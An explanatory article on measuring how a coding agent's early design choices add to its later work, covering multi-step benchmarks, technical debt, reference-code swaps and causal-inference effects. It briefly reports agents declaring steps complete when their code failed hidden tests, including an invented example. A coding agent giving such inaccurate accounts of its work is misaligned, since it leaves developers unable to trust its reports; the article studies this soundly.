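# Measuring how much a coding agent's early design choices add to its later work

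## Why a late failure does not show what caused it

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software requests on its own. It reads and edits the project's files, runs commands and tests, and stops when the model signals that the work is complete. Developers usually make a series of requests, first for a component and then for extensions to it, so the agent builds on code it wrote itself. If the sixth request fails, the cause may lie in that request or in something the agent did during the first. Researchers try to distinguish these causes by replacing the agent's early code with someone else's and running the same later request again.

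### How hidden tests grade a chain of steps

A test is a short program that calls the code with a known input and compares the output with the expected one. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare agents, hide the grading tests so that the agent cannot write its code to fit them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) built chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects and graded each request in the usual way. The tests that the developers added with a change must fail before the agent's work and pass after it (fail-to-pass tests). Tests that already passed must still pass (pass-to-pass tests), which checks that the agent has not broken existing behaviour.

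In a multi-step evaluation, each request is a step, and each step starts from the repository exactly as the agent left it after the previous one. This starting state is the whole repository, including source code, configuration, the agent's own tests and any notes it wrote. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the agent gets the next request whether or not its last submission passed, and nobody tells it the result. So an agent can carry on building after an unnoticed mistake, which is work it submitted as complete but which failed the hidden tests.

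In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) ran nine models on 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, allowing two to four hours for each step. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but passed every step of a task in only 18.5% of its runs. Across all the models, a step succeeded 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% of the time after a failed one.

That gap may have causes other than the difficulty of building on bad code. The steps that follow a failure come disproportionately from weak models and hard tasks, where failures would continue from any starting state. Most of the graders also re-test old behaviour, so one unrepaired error can make the agent fail the next step, no matter how well it does the new work.

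### Technical debt, and a reward that leaves it out

Code can pass all its tests and still make later changes harder. Programmers call this technical debt, a metaphor from the programmer Ward Cunningham. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management (TDM Guide for Practitioners)* (2026) defines debt as design or implementation choices that are expedient in the short term but make future changes impossible or more work. Interest is the extra work the debt causes while it stays in the code, and repayment is the work of removing it. The guide adds that debt is a problem only if somebody plans to change the affected part. The size of a debt therefore depends on which requests come next, so nobody can measure it from the code alone.

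The usual training of coding agents does not penalize early design choices that add to later work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe the common method, in which an attempt earns 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 if not, and its weight in training is that reward minus the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each failing one −0.25. A clean solution and a messy one that both pass get the same 0.75. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also criticizes binary rewards for this. The weights do not depend on the next request, because the attempt ends before that request exists.

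Dong and colleagues have a second model rank the passing attempts by quality and shift weight towards the better ones. This adds a judgement of maintainability but still doesn't measure how much work a later change takes. A binary reward neither encourages nor discourages shortcuts (early choices that satisfy the current task and make later changes harder).

### A program that hard-codes its file format

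Suppose a developer asks for a small program to track expenses, with four commands: add, list, total and delete. The program keeps its data in a CSV file, which is plain text with commas between the values. The agent writes a separate function for each command. Each function opens the file and splits the rows at the commas, and add and delete also write the file back, so the code assumes CSV in six places. Another programmer writes one function to load the data and one to save it for the commands to call, and both programs pass every test.

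The next request is for a second format, JSON, which stores each value beside its name. The other programmer changes two functions. The agent has to change code in six places and gets five right. It misses the part of delete that writes the file, so deleting an expense from a JSON file rewrites the file as CSV rows. The agent's tests cover deletion only for CSV files, so they pass, and the agent reports that the request is complete.

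The third request is to add a currency to every expense and give a separate total in each currency. The tidy program has four pieces of format code to update, while the agent's program has eleven and lacks a twelfth that it needs. The agent reports success, but its code fails the hidden tests.

In *Agentic Debt*, a developer at the company Tano recounts how an agent kept changing the wrong one of three nearly identical copies of some interface code. The developer merged the copies, deleting about 2,000 lines, and the agent then built the feature on the first try. This suggests that the duplication caused the earlier failures, but the agent made only one attempt after the clean-up, and by then the developer understood the code much better.

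### SlopCodeBench watches the decline

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of how an agent's code changes as the agent keeps extending it. The newest version has 36 problems with a total of 196 steps, up from 20 problems and 93 steps. The problems are handwritten, and each specification describes only the commands, inputs and outputs that a user of the program would see. It prescribes no function names or modules, and the agent never sees the tests, so the architecture is entirely the agent's choice. In one problem, the agent builds a code-search tool for Python files. The second step adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searching by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-codes Python in the first step makes more work for itself in the second and again in the fifth. Each step starts a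 new conversation, and only the working directory carries over from the previous step.

Gabriel Orlanski's post *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* includes some of the code from the 20-problem version. The search tool that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wrote builds the same output record in four separate places, and all four need editing whenever the output format changes.

The authors score the code itself in two ways. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, and weights it by the function's length in source lines (SLOC):

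$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of all functions with } CC > 10}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

If a program has one 100-line function of complexity 16 and ten 16-line functions of complexity 3, the large function has a mass of 160 and each small one has a mass of 12, so erosion is 160/280, or about 0.57. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines.

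None of the 15 models passed every step of any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of steps under the strict rule, which includes all the tests from earlier steps, and 28.1% without those earlier tests. The pass rate on core tests, which cover only behaviour that the specification states or shows, fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost of a step rose 2.2 times. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Mean erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-maintained Python projects, though those projects were not built to the same specifications. Prompts that asked for clean code lowered both scores at the start but did little to slow their growth.

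Newer models have changed the results less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra had the best strict rate on the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* in November 2026, at 16.3%. Its verbosity was 0.16, half of GPT 5.5's, but its erosion was slightly higher.

Quality falls and failures mount over the same steps, but the study gives little reason to think that erosion causes the failures. Erosion's correlation with the next step's pass rate is −0.018, which is practically zero, and its correlation with the next step's cost is 0.167. Program length predicts cost much better, at 0.502. Part of the fall in strict scores also comes from the scoring itself, since a mistake in step 2 fails every later step until somebody repairs it.

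*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) reports an experiment on 35 of the problems. Some agents received a running list of overly complex functions and untested lines, while others received only a general reminder to keep the code maintainable. With the list, GPT-6 Luna's erosion dropped from 0.70 to nearly zero. The share of hidden tests that its final code passed changed by −2.8 percentage points (95% interval −6.3 to +0.8), and none of the other three models showed a detectable gain either. Chapados and colleagues suspect that these programs are too small, and the chains too short, for good structure to help. The agents also achieved much of the drop by splitting large functions, which does not necessarily make the next change easier. The experiment is therefore evidence against erosion as an explanation of the failures, but much weaker evidence against technical debt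 in general.

### Rival explanations of the same failure

The third step of the expense program may have failed because the format code was scattered, and the agent updated ten pieces but forgot the eleventh. In that case, worse code caused the failure. But the agent may instead have done the currency work perfectly and failed a test that deletes an expense from a JSON file, a feature that has been broken since the second step. The cause would then be an earlier mistake that went unnoticed. Such mistakes are common. Zeng and colleagues labelled a sample of agents' final reports and found that in 52% of failed steps, the agent declared the work complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. The two explanations also overlap here, because having six copies of the format code made it easier to overlook one.

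The third request may also have been a harder task. Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models on 280 chains. On the first attempt, all ten failed 16% of the chains and all ten completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one such chain would be expected. Some requests are evidently harder than others, and if the harder ones happen to come late, performance declines along the chain even if bad code plays no part.

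The agent may also have failed because of a limit in its own ability, which it would hit from any starting state. In a page-layout task that Zeng and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but misunderstood how to size floating elements. Two public tests covered these elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. It is not clear that tidier earlier code would have corrected this misunderstanding. Lack of time explains few of these failures, since only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit.

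A long conversation can also harm later work. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) keeps one agent session open for a whole task, so by the later steps the model's context holds a long record of old instructions and output. In the expense program, the model might still act on the original instruction that all data is CSV. SlopCodeBench prevents this by opening a new conversation at every step, but the agent must then work out from the code alone why it was written that way.

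A late failure may also come from a faulty test that rejects correct code. For example, a hidden test might require "EUR 12.50" when the request didn't specify whether the currency or the amount comes first. When OpenAI had people check a sample of SWE-bench, a widely used set of real bug reports, they flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, according to Zeng and colleagues. In a chain, a faulty test can fail every later step that runs it again.

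Finally, a late failure may be due to chance, because agents do not behave identically twice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs and found that a benchmark score based on one run per task moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Results on single tasks vary even more. In Multi-step SWE, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its runs but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four tries.

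### Breaking the chain on purpose

Orlanski and colleagues deliberately never correct the agent's code between steps. They point out that replacing it with a reference solution would break the causal chain from early decisions to later degradation. That choice suits their purpose, which is to observe how an agent handles the consequences of its own decisions. But without such a replacement, any of the explanations above could still account for a late failure, and more runs of the same kind only rule out chance.

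Finding the cause of a late failure requires interrupting the agent's continuous run. The experimenter runs the third step from the agent's own repository, and again from a reference implementation, which is code for the earlier steps that passes their tests and was usually written by the project's developers or the benchmark's creators. Replacing the agent's code with the reference is called a swap. Both runs start a new conversation and use the same request, tests and agent, so a hard task, a faulty test or a limit of the agent is present in both. If the step reliably succeeds from the reference and reliably fails from the agent's own code, the starting code caused the difference. The uninterrupted run is still needed as one half of the comparison.

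Zeng and colleagues leave such a baseline to future work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) runs every later task in this paired way, and *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) includes a case where both versions pass the current tests but the same later change succeeds only on the human-written version. In the expense program, though, swapping the whole repository for the reference would remove both the scattered format code and the broken delete command, so either removal could explain a later success.

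## Choosing which effect to measure

Running the same later step from two versions of the earlier code gives two success rates. What the difference between them measures depends on who does the later work, which two versions the experimenter compares, and whether both versions work. Some notation helps to keep track of these choices. Let

$$Y_j(a, s)$$

be the outcome of later step $j$ when agent $a$ starts it from state $s$. The outcome is 1 if the step passes its hidden tests and 0 if it does not, though it could also be a cost, such as the price of the run. Agent $a$ is the follow-on agent, meaning whichever agent does the later step, no matter who wrote the earlier code. In the expense program, $Y_3(a, s)$ is 1 if agent $a$ gets the currency totals right, and $s$ is either the program with scattered format code or the tidy one.

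### Seeing both outcomes

In most fields, a researcher can see only one such outcome. *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, a section of an online statistics textbook, gives the example of a patient who receives the standard treatment and lives for four more years. With the new surgery she would have died after one year, but nobody can observe that. Statisticians call the two results potential outcomes, and they call the inability to observe both the fundamental problem of causal inference. They usually deal with this by assigning many patients to the treatments at random and comparing the averages.

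Pearl (2013) notes in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that repeated tests on the same individual are rarely feasible. Code is easier to study because experimenters can routinely repeat tests on a saved repository, and a swap lets them see both outcomes.

Since agents vary from run to run, a single pair of runs can still show an effect in the wrong direction. *RippleCP* (2026), which compares matched runs of coding agents from a common saved state, repeats the unstable cases and never discards a pair because of the sign of its measured effect. *ReplayRCA* (2026) runs five continuations from a restored state with a changed action and, as a placebo, five more with the agent's original action to measure how often a restart alone leads to success. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* allows a similar check because both of its conditions start the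 first step from identical code. Their success rates on that step still differed by 1.8 percentage points.

The saved state must include everything that carries over between steps. If the agent keeps one conversation going for the whole task, that includes the transcript. Swapping only the files would then leave the agent with a record of code that no longer exists. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which an experimenter edits an error out of the transcript but leaves the damage in the files. To measure the whole effect of the error, the experimenter has to branch off before it happened or replace the transcript and the files together.

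### The carry-over effect and the authorship effect

The carry-over effect is the whole difference that the agent's earlier work makes to a later step:

$$\text{carry-over} = E[Y_j(a, s_{\text{own}}) - Y_j(a, s_{\text{ref}})]$$

Here $E$ is the average over tasks and repeated runs, $s_{\text{own}}$ is the repository as the agent left it, whether or not it is correct, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference implementation of the same steps. A negative value means the agent does worse on its own code than on the reference.

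The authorship effect is the same difference when both states are certified, which means that they pass every hidden test of the steps so far:

$$\text{authorship} = E[Y_j(a, s_{\text{own}}^{\text{cert}}) - Y_j(a, s_{\text{ref}}^{\text{cert}})]$$

Someone who plans to leave an agent alone for twenty requests needs to know the size of the carry-over effect, since nobody will catch the mistakes, while someone who thoroughly tests the result of each request before making the next needs to know the size of the authorship effect.

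In an invented example, agent A passes 92% of first steps. On later steps, it passes 80% when starting from reference code and 68% when starting from its own. The 12-point gap between 80% and 68% is the carry-over effect, because it compares the same tasks from two starting states. The 12-point drop from 92% to 80% occurs even with reference code, so it comes from the later tasks, which may be harder or involve a larger program. Explaining that drop requires separate controls for difficulty. Someone who saw only the uninterrupted run would see a 24-point drop and might attribute all of it to A's code.

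### Taking the mistakes out

Certification is meant to remove the harm from unnoticed mistakes and leave only the harm from code that works but is hard to extend.

Causal inference has a name for what is left. A controlled direct effect is the effect of one cause on an outcome when the experimenter also sets an intermediate variable to a chosen value. In Pearl's notation, for a cause $X$, an intermediate variable $Z$ and an outcome $Y$,

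$$CDE_z(x, x^*; Y) = E(Y_{xz} - Y_{x^*z})$$

where $x^*$ is the reference value of the cause, $x$ is the value under study, and $z$ is the same on both sides. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease too. Comparing treated with untreated patients gives the total effect, including the part that runs through the aspirin. To get the direct effect, a researcher prescribes the same dose of aspirin to everyone.

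In a swap, the author of the earlier code corresponds to the drug, and the mistakes correspond to the aspirin. Certification sets the mistakes to zero, or at least those the hidden tests can detect, so the authorship effect is a controlled direct effect. In the expense program, certification would repair the delete command on the agent's side but leave the format code in twelve places instead of four.

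Certification removes some of the harm that bad design does, because it also removes mistakes that the design made more likely, such as the broken delete command. The authorship effect can therefore be small even when the code's structure keeps causing errors.

Nor does subtracting the authorship effect from the carry-over effect leave a clean "effect of mistakes". Suppose A's success on later steps depends on its starting code as follows:

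| Earlier code | No mistake | One unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 75% |
| A's own | 76% | 56% |

Suppose also that 40% of A's own starting states contain a mistake, spread evenly over the tasks. (Six steps at a 92% pass rate would produce about that many if A never repaired anything.) A's average from its own code is then 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 56 = 68%, as before. The authorship effect is −4 points, so it accounts for 4 of the 12 points. The other 8 come from mistakes in A's code, where each one lowers success by 20 points. In the reference code, the same mistakes would lower the average by only 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. The remaining 6 of those 8 points arise because a mistake does more damage in code that is hard to change.

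*Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) shows that the total effect minus the controlled direct effect equals the indirect effect if the two causes do not interact, but generally not otherwise. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out that the direct effect also depends on the level at which the experimenter holds the intermediate variable. In the table, A's authorship lowers the score by 4 points when the code works and by 19 when both versions contain a mistake.

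Another difficulty is that certification in practice often means filtering cases rather than intervening on them. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces controlled direct effects to a 1986 paper by Robins and stresses that holding a variable fixed requires an intervention. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* instead keeps only the cases where the agent's earlier work happened to pass. Both runs still face the same task, so the comparison is fair for each task it keeps, but those tasks are easier. Starting from the developers' code, agents succeeded on 54.3% of the tasks kept and 23.7% of those removed. Cuadron and Gupta come closer to an intervention by having the agent retry each request until its code passes, although in some repositories its code never passes.

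### Swapping in either direction

An experimenter can put reference code into the agent's history and look for a recovery, or put the agent's code into the reference history and look for a new failure. If the swap replaces the whole repository, both directions compare the same two states. The two directions can give different results if the swap replaces only some of the earlier steps.

Suppose two steps come before the later one. Write $s_{AR}$ for the state in which the agent wrote the first step and the reference author wrote the second, and likewise for the other combinations. Putting the agent's first step into the reference history measures

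$$E[Y_j(a, s_{AR}) - Y_j(a, s_{RR})]$$

and putting the reference's first step into the agent's history measures

$$E[Y_j(a, s_{AA}) - Y_j(a, s_{RA})]$$

Both are effects of the agent's first step, but they differ in whether the later task builds on the reference's second step or the agent's.

The scattered format code from the first step and the broken delete command from the second might each be enough to make the currency request fail. In that case, putting the agent's first step into the reference history turns a success into a failure, so the first step appears to be entirely to blame. Putting the reference's first step into the agent's history changes nothing, because the delete command is still broken, so the first step appears harmless. If the request fails only when both flaws are present, the results are reversed. The agent's first step does no harm in the reference history, but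 replacing it in the agent's history makes the request succeed.

The same ambiguity arises in statistics. *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator* distinguishes a "pure" direct effect, measured with the intermediate variable at the value it would have without the treatment, from a "total" direct effect, measured with that variable at the value it would have with the treatment. For code, the direction of the swap should depend on the decision being made. A team wondering whether to rewrite an agent's first component already has the agent's later code, so it should put the reference component into the agent's history. A team wondering whether to let an agent write one component of a well-maintained project should put the agent's component into the reference history. Some mixed states will not run, because the agent's second step may call functions that exist only in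 its own first step.

### What the reference contributes

Each of these effects is relative to a reference implementation, whose developers may also have taken shortcuts that make later work harder. An authorship effect of zero means that the agent's code is as good a base for later work as the reference, which may not be very good. Using a reference written by someone else could make the effect larger or smaller, or reverse its sign.

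The developers' code also has an advantage that has little to do with quality, because the project's later commits were written on top of it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* describes an agent that had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developer redefined some old Python 2 names once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that step and the next. But later commits used the redefined names, which did not exist in the agent's version, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in code unrelated to the task. The failures came partly from a real weakness in the agent's narrow fix and partly from later developers writing for the other version.

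The hidden tests can have the same bias. Cuadron and Gupta dropped 14 chains after finding that a model failed a test on its own earlier code but passed it on the developers' code, because the test depended on the developers' implementation and not just the specified behaviour. If they had kept such tests, the failures would have counted as debt.

Models may also know the developers' code from training. When Cuadron and Gupta showed Claude Opus 5.5 the first 40% of each sampled change from their benchmark, it reproduced the rest nearly word for word 19.2% of the time. They found no measurable sign that models did better on memorized repositories, but their intervals were too wide to rule out an advantage.

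### Who does the later work

When agent B starts from the same two states, it passes 90% of the later steps from the reference and 84% from A's code. The same early code therefore lowers A's pass rate by 12 points but B's by only 6.

B may search the project more thoroughly before editing, or may notice a mistake that A would make again. Whatever the reason, a debt figure depends on the code, the later task and the follow-on agent. If A's figure improves after A is upgraded, its new code may be easier to extend, or the new A may be better at working with bad code. Giving both versions of the code to the same follow-on agent would distinguish these explanations.

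*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the follow-on agent matters. The study interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and gave the saved repositories to three other runs, each with a different model. Qwen solved 46.4% of the tasks, Gemma 42.5% and Devstral 34.3%. Those rates partly reflect general ability, so it is more useful to compare how much each model improved when it also received a log of the earlier agent's work. Success rose by 6.1 points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral, which means that working without the log lowered Devstral's success rate by more than twice as much as the others'.

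The effect of inheriting another agent's code can even change sign. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a strong and a weak model take over each other's edits partway through a task, without seeing the earlier conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 72.4% of the tasks when it started from Haiku 4.5's edits, compared with 79.2% when it worked alone from the original code. Haiku solved 60.9% from Opus's edits and 54.6% alone. Haiku probably gained because unfinished edits contain part of the solution, so these numbers can't be used to estimate the debt in finished steps.

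The follow-on worker may also be a person. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers describe accepting agent-written code before they understood it, and some of them hand the debugging back to an agent. Such code could add little work for an agent but a lot for a person. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* leaves out the condition in which people build on agent code, because that would have required recruiting many developers.

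The later task matters just as much. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines outdated lines in the files that describe a project's commands and layout to agents. Agents followed an outdated test command almost every time, because nearly every task involves running the tests, but they never followed an outdated code location, because no task needed that code. The outdated lines also led to extra work but not failed tasks, so an experiment that recorded only success would have found no debt.

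### Points, ratios and odds

Even with the code, tasks and agents settled, the same results can look quite different depending on the arithmetic. These are the invented results again:

| Follow-on agent | Success from reference | Success from A's code | Difference | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of failure rates | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% | −12 points | 0.85 | 1.6 | 1.88 |
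| B | 90% | 84% | −6 points | 0.93 | 1.6 | 1.71 |

A's code raises A's failure rate from 20% to 32% and B's from 10% to 16%. The harm to A is twice the harm to B when measured as a difference in points (12 against 6), but equal when measured as a ratio of failure rates (1.6 for both). The odds of failure are the failures divided by the successes, so A's odds rise from 20/80 to 32/68. The resulting odds ratio of 1.88 makes the harm look greater than the ratio of 1.6 does.

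Absolute and relative effects also diverge in real results. Cuadron and Gupta compare how often a request fails after a correct step and after an unnoticed mistake. Claude Fable 5's failure rate rose from 3.8% to 21.8%, and GLM-5.2's from 11.9% to 29.3%. Both rates rose by 17 or 18 percentage points, but Fable 5's increased 5.8-fold and GLM-5.2's 2.5-fold, mainly because Fable 5's started so low. When the outcome is the amount of work, the ratio can be the more stable measure. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the log of earlier work cut the median number of actions and tool outputs from 99 to 41, from 49 to 21 and from 175 to 73. These reductions range from 28 to 102, but all three are 57–59%.

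For success rates, the difference in percentage points is the best default. It converts directly into extra failures per hundred tasks and, unlike an odds ratio, averages properly over easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and bad code lowers success from 90% to 75% on the easy ones and from 50% to 25% on the hard ones. The drops of 15 and 25 points average to the overall drop of 20, from 70% to 50%. The odds ratio for failure is 3 in each group but only 2.33 overall. However, the difference in points depends on the starting rate. If an agent fails only 3% of tasks when it starts from bad code, the bad code can't have lowered its success rate by more than 3 points. Reporting both success rates lets readers calculate whichever summary they want.

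Odds ratios need particular care when they cover only discordant pairs, which are later tasks that succeed from one starting state and fail from the other. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* gives an odds ratio of 1.83 for early agent code that changed how a program checks input or handles errors. Among the discordant pairs, such a change multiplied by 1.83 the odds that the human-written version succeeded. This doesn't mean that the change made failure 83% more likely.

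### Reading a reported figure

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* reports three results that could each be called "the debt of agent code", and they differ by which tests count and which runs are included. Over all 1,996 pairs of runs, the agents' own code lowered success by 5.6 points if only the new task's tests counted, and by 14.0 points if all the earlier tests also had to pass. Where the agent's starting code was certified and had not already solved the next task, the difference was +2.7 points, with a 95% interval that included zero.

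So a reader should first find out which two starting states produced a figure, and whether both were certified. If they were, the reader should check whether the agent had to repair its code or the researchers dropped the tasks it failed. The reader should also check which agent did the later work, since a figure for agents building on their own code may not apply to a team that uses a different agent. The choice of tests matters too, as the gap between 5.6 and 14.0 points shows. If the figure is a ratio, the reader needs the two rates behind it. A figure with no reference run, such as agent A's 24-point drop, does not measure debt.

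## Replacing all the earlier work with a reference

The simplest swap replaces everything the agent has written so far, including its mistakes, with the reference, so it measures the carry-over effect. Several benchmarks from 2026 run later steps from both the agent's own code and the reference. Agents generally do much better from the reference, often by 20 percentage points or more, but most of these benchmarks change other things at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the agents' code.

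### Fast-forwarding to the reference state

Fast-forwarding a repository means bringing it to the state it would be in if the reference author had done all the earlier steps. For *EvoCode-Bench*, engineers wrote a script for each step that makes only that step's changes, so running the first four scripts in order produces the reference starting state for step 5. The engineers also ran each task's scripts from beginning to end and required the code to pass its tests after every step.

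A comparison for later step $j$ then goes like this:

1. Let the agent work through the steps in order, and save the repository and its installed packages before each one.
2. In a fresh copy of the original environment, apply the reference changes for steps 1 to $j-1$ and confirm that the result passes its tests.
3. Give the agent the instruction for step $j$ twice, once in its own saved repository and once in the reference repository, with a new conversation each time.
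4. Run the same hidden tests on both results.
5. Repeat both runs.

For the currency request, the third in the expense program, the experimenter would start from an empty directory, add the tidy program with its four commands, add its JSON support, and only then give the agent the request.

Both runs of step 1 start from identical code, so comparing them provides a free check on the whole procedure.

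### What has to match on both sides

The tests must accept any code that behaves correctly. In EvoCode-Bench, they run the program and check its output, not its function names or file layout. The agent's code is known only to have passed the earlier tests, and may not resemble the reference. When a request replaces an old requirement, the tests for the old behaviour change too. As a further safeguard, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, had one author write the tests and another write the reference from the same specification, in separate workspaces. Their benchmark has a reference version of every stage, but they use these only to validate the tests. Every run starts from the original repository, so the results don't show the effect of swaps.

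Both repositories must also contain whatever the later step relies on. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the medical-imaging library MONAI that the developers fixed by changing five files. The agent changed only the two files named in the bug report, and a later test failed because it needed the other changes. Jin and colleagues count this as the agent's error, but they acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier reports. Such tests make the agent's code look worse than it is. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by telling the agent which function signatures the tests expect.

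Installed packages can cause the same problem. One task in *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) upgrades a database library from version 8 to version 9, which changes the import path and the way code is attached to database calls. If an agent skipped the upgrade and the next step's environment contained only version 9, the agent's code would not compile, and every test would fail. The specifications therefore list the package changes.

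Finally, both runs need the same time limit, turn limit, and conversation history. The simplest way to match the history is to start a new conversation in both. Measuring the effect of memory then requires a third run with the agent's repository and the old conversation.

### EvoCode-Bench's two scores

EvoCode-Bench has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each (called rounds in the paper), for a total of 227 steps. In the longest kind of task, the agent builds a command-line tool for processing CSV files. Step 5 replaces the tool's checksum method, and step 10 renames the field that stores the checksum and adds a command that compares two sets of records. An agent that starts step 10 from the reference can concentrate on those two changes, but if it starts from its own code, its success also depends on how well it removed the old checksums in step 5.

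The benchmark gives each of 13 agents two scores. For the multi-step score, MT@4, the agent makes four attempts at the whole task, and each attempt keeps the same repository and conversation throughout. An attempt ends at its first failed step, and all the remaining steps count as failures. A step earns credit if any of the four attempts passes it. For the single-step score, SR, the experimenters fast-forward the repository before each step, and the agent gets one attempt at it. In symbols,

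$$\text{MT@4} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{t} \frac{1}{N_t} \sum_{i} \max_{a \le 4} r_{t,a,i} \qquad\qquad \text{SR} = \frac{\sum_{t,i} s_{t,i}}{\sum_t N_t}$$

where $D$ is the set of tasks, $N_t$ is the number of steps in task $t$, $r_{t,a,i}$ is 1 if attempt $a$ passes step $i$, and $s_{t,i}$ is 1 if the agent passes step $i$ from the reference.

| Agent | MT@4 | SR | SR minus MT@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
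| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 34.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.6 | 44.1 | 39.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.3 | 7.9 | −9.4 |

For 12 of the 13 agents, SR is 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4. The ranking also changes: Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on SR but third on MT@4. When agents start from the reference, they pass 52–57% of steps at every position from 3 to 8, so later steps do not seem to be harder in themselves. MT@4, however, keeps falling, from 46.7% at step 1 to 26.9% at step 3 and 15.8% at step 8. The paper attributes much of this decline to the accumulated state of the agents' workspaces.

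The two scores differ in too many ways to support that conclusion. MT@4 allows four attempts and SR only one, which raises MT@4. But MT@4 also counts every step after a failure as failed, which lowers it, probably by much more. MT@4 weights tasks equally, while SR weights steps equally, so long tasks count for more in SR. The agent also keeps its conversation history in the multi-step runs but not in the single-step ones.

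The scoring rules alone can produce a gap of 22 to 39 points between SR and MT@4, which is almost exactly the published range. Suppose that the starting code makes no difference, that every task has nine steps, and that an agent passes half of all steps, so its SR is 50%. If each attempt at each step is an independent coin toss, its MT@4 is 28%. If instead it always passes a randomly scattered half of the steps and always fails the rest, extra attempts don't help and its MT@4 is only 11%.

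The paper argues that the extra attempts can't explain the gap, because MT@4 is higher than SR at step 1 and lower from step 2 onwards. That is correct, but the rule of stopping at the first failure produces the same reversal.

A better comparison within the same data would match the later steps that an agent actually ran with reference runs of the same steps, leaving out the steps that nobody attempted. Since an attempt continues only after a pass, each of those later steps started from the agent's own code in a certified state. The published rates give a rough idea of how those steps went. Where at least one attempt passed step 4, at least one also passed step 5 in 93% of cases, while the equivalent figure for moving from step 1 to step 2 is 78%. The attempts that get this far come from stronger agents on easier tasks, so the 93% doesn't measure how good their code is. But the MT@4 curve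 can clearly fall without each new step being riskier than the last.

### Why a one-sided count misleads

EvoCode-Bench also reports that 57.0% of the steps that failed in the multi-step runs were solvable from the reference state. Some steps would succeed on a second try from any starting state, so this figure is not the share of failures that the agents' own earlier code caused.

Imagine 400 steps, each with a 75% chance of success from either state, and suppose that luck in one run is independent of luck in the other. The expected results are:

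| | Succeeds from the reference | Fails from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds from the agent's own code | 225 | 75 |
| Fails from the agent's own code | 75 | 25 |

The starting code has no effect here, but it appears to cause 75% of the failures, because the agent fails 100 steps from its own code and solves 75 of them from the reference. We can see the mistake by counting in the other direction, since the agent also fails 100 steps from the reference and solves 75 of those from its own code.

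When the steps vary in difficulty, the misleading share is smaller. Let $p$ be a step's chance of success, the same from either state. The expected share of failures that look solvable from the other state is then

$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]}$$

where $E$ is the average over all steps. If half the steps have a 95% chance and the other half a 55% chance, the average is still 75% but the share drops to 59%. If every step is either certain or impossible, the share is zero. So without any effect of the starting code, a one-sided count can give any figure from zero up to the average success rate. A reader who sees only the 57% has no way to tell what the figure would have been by chance.

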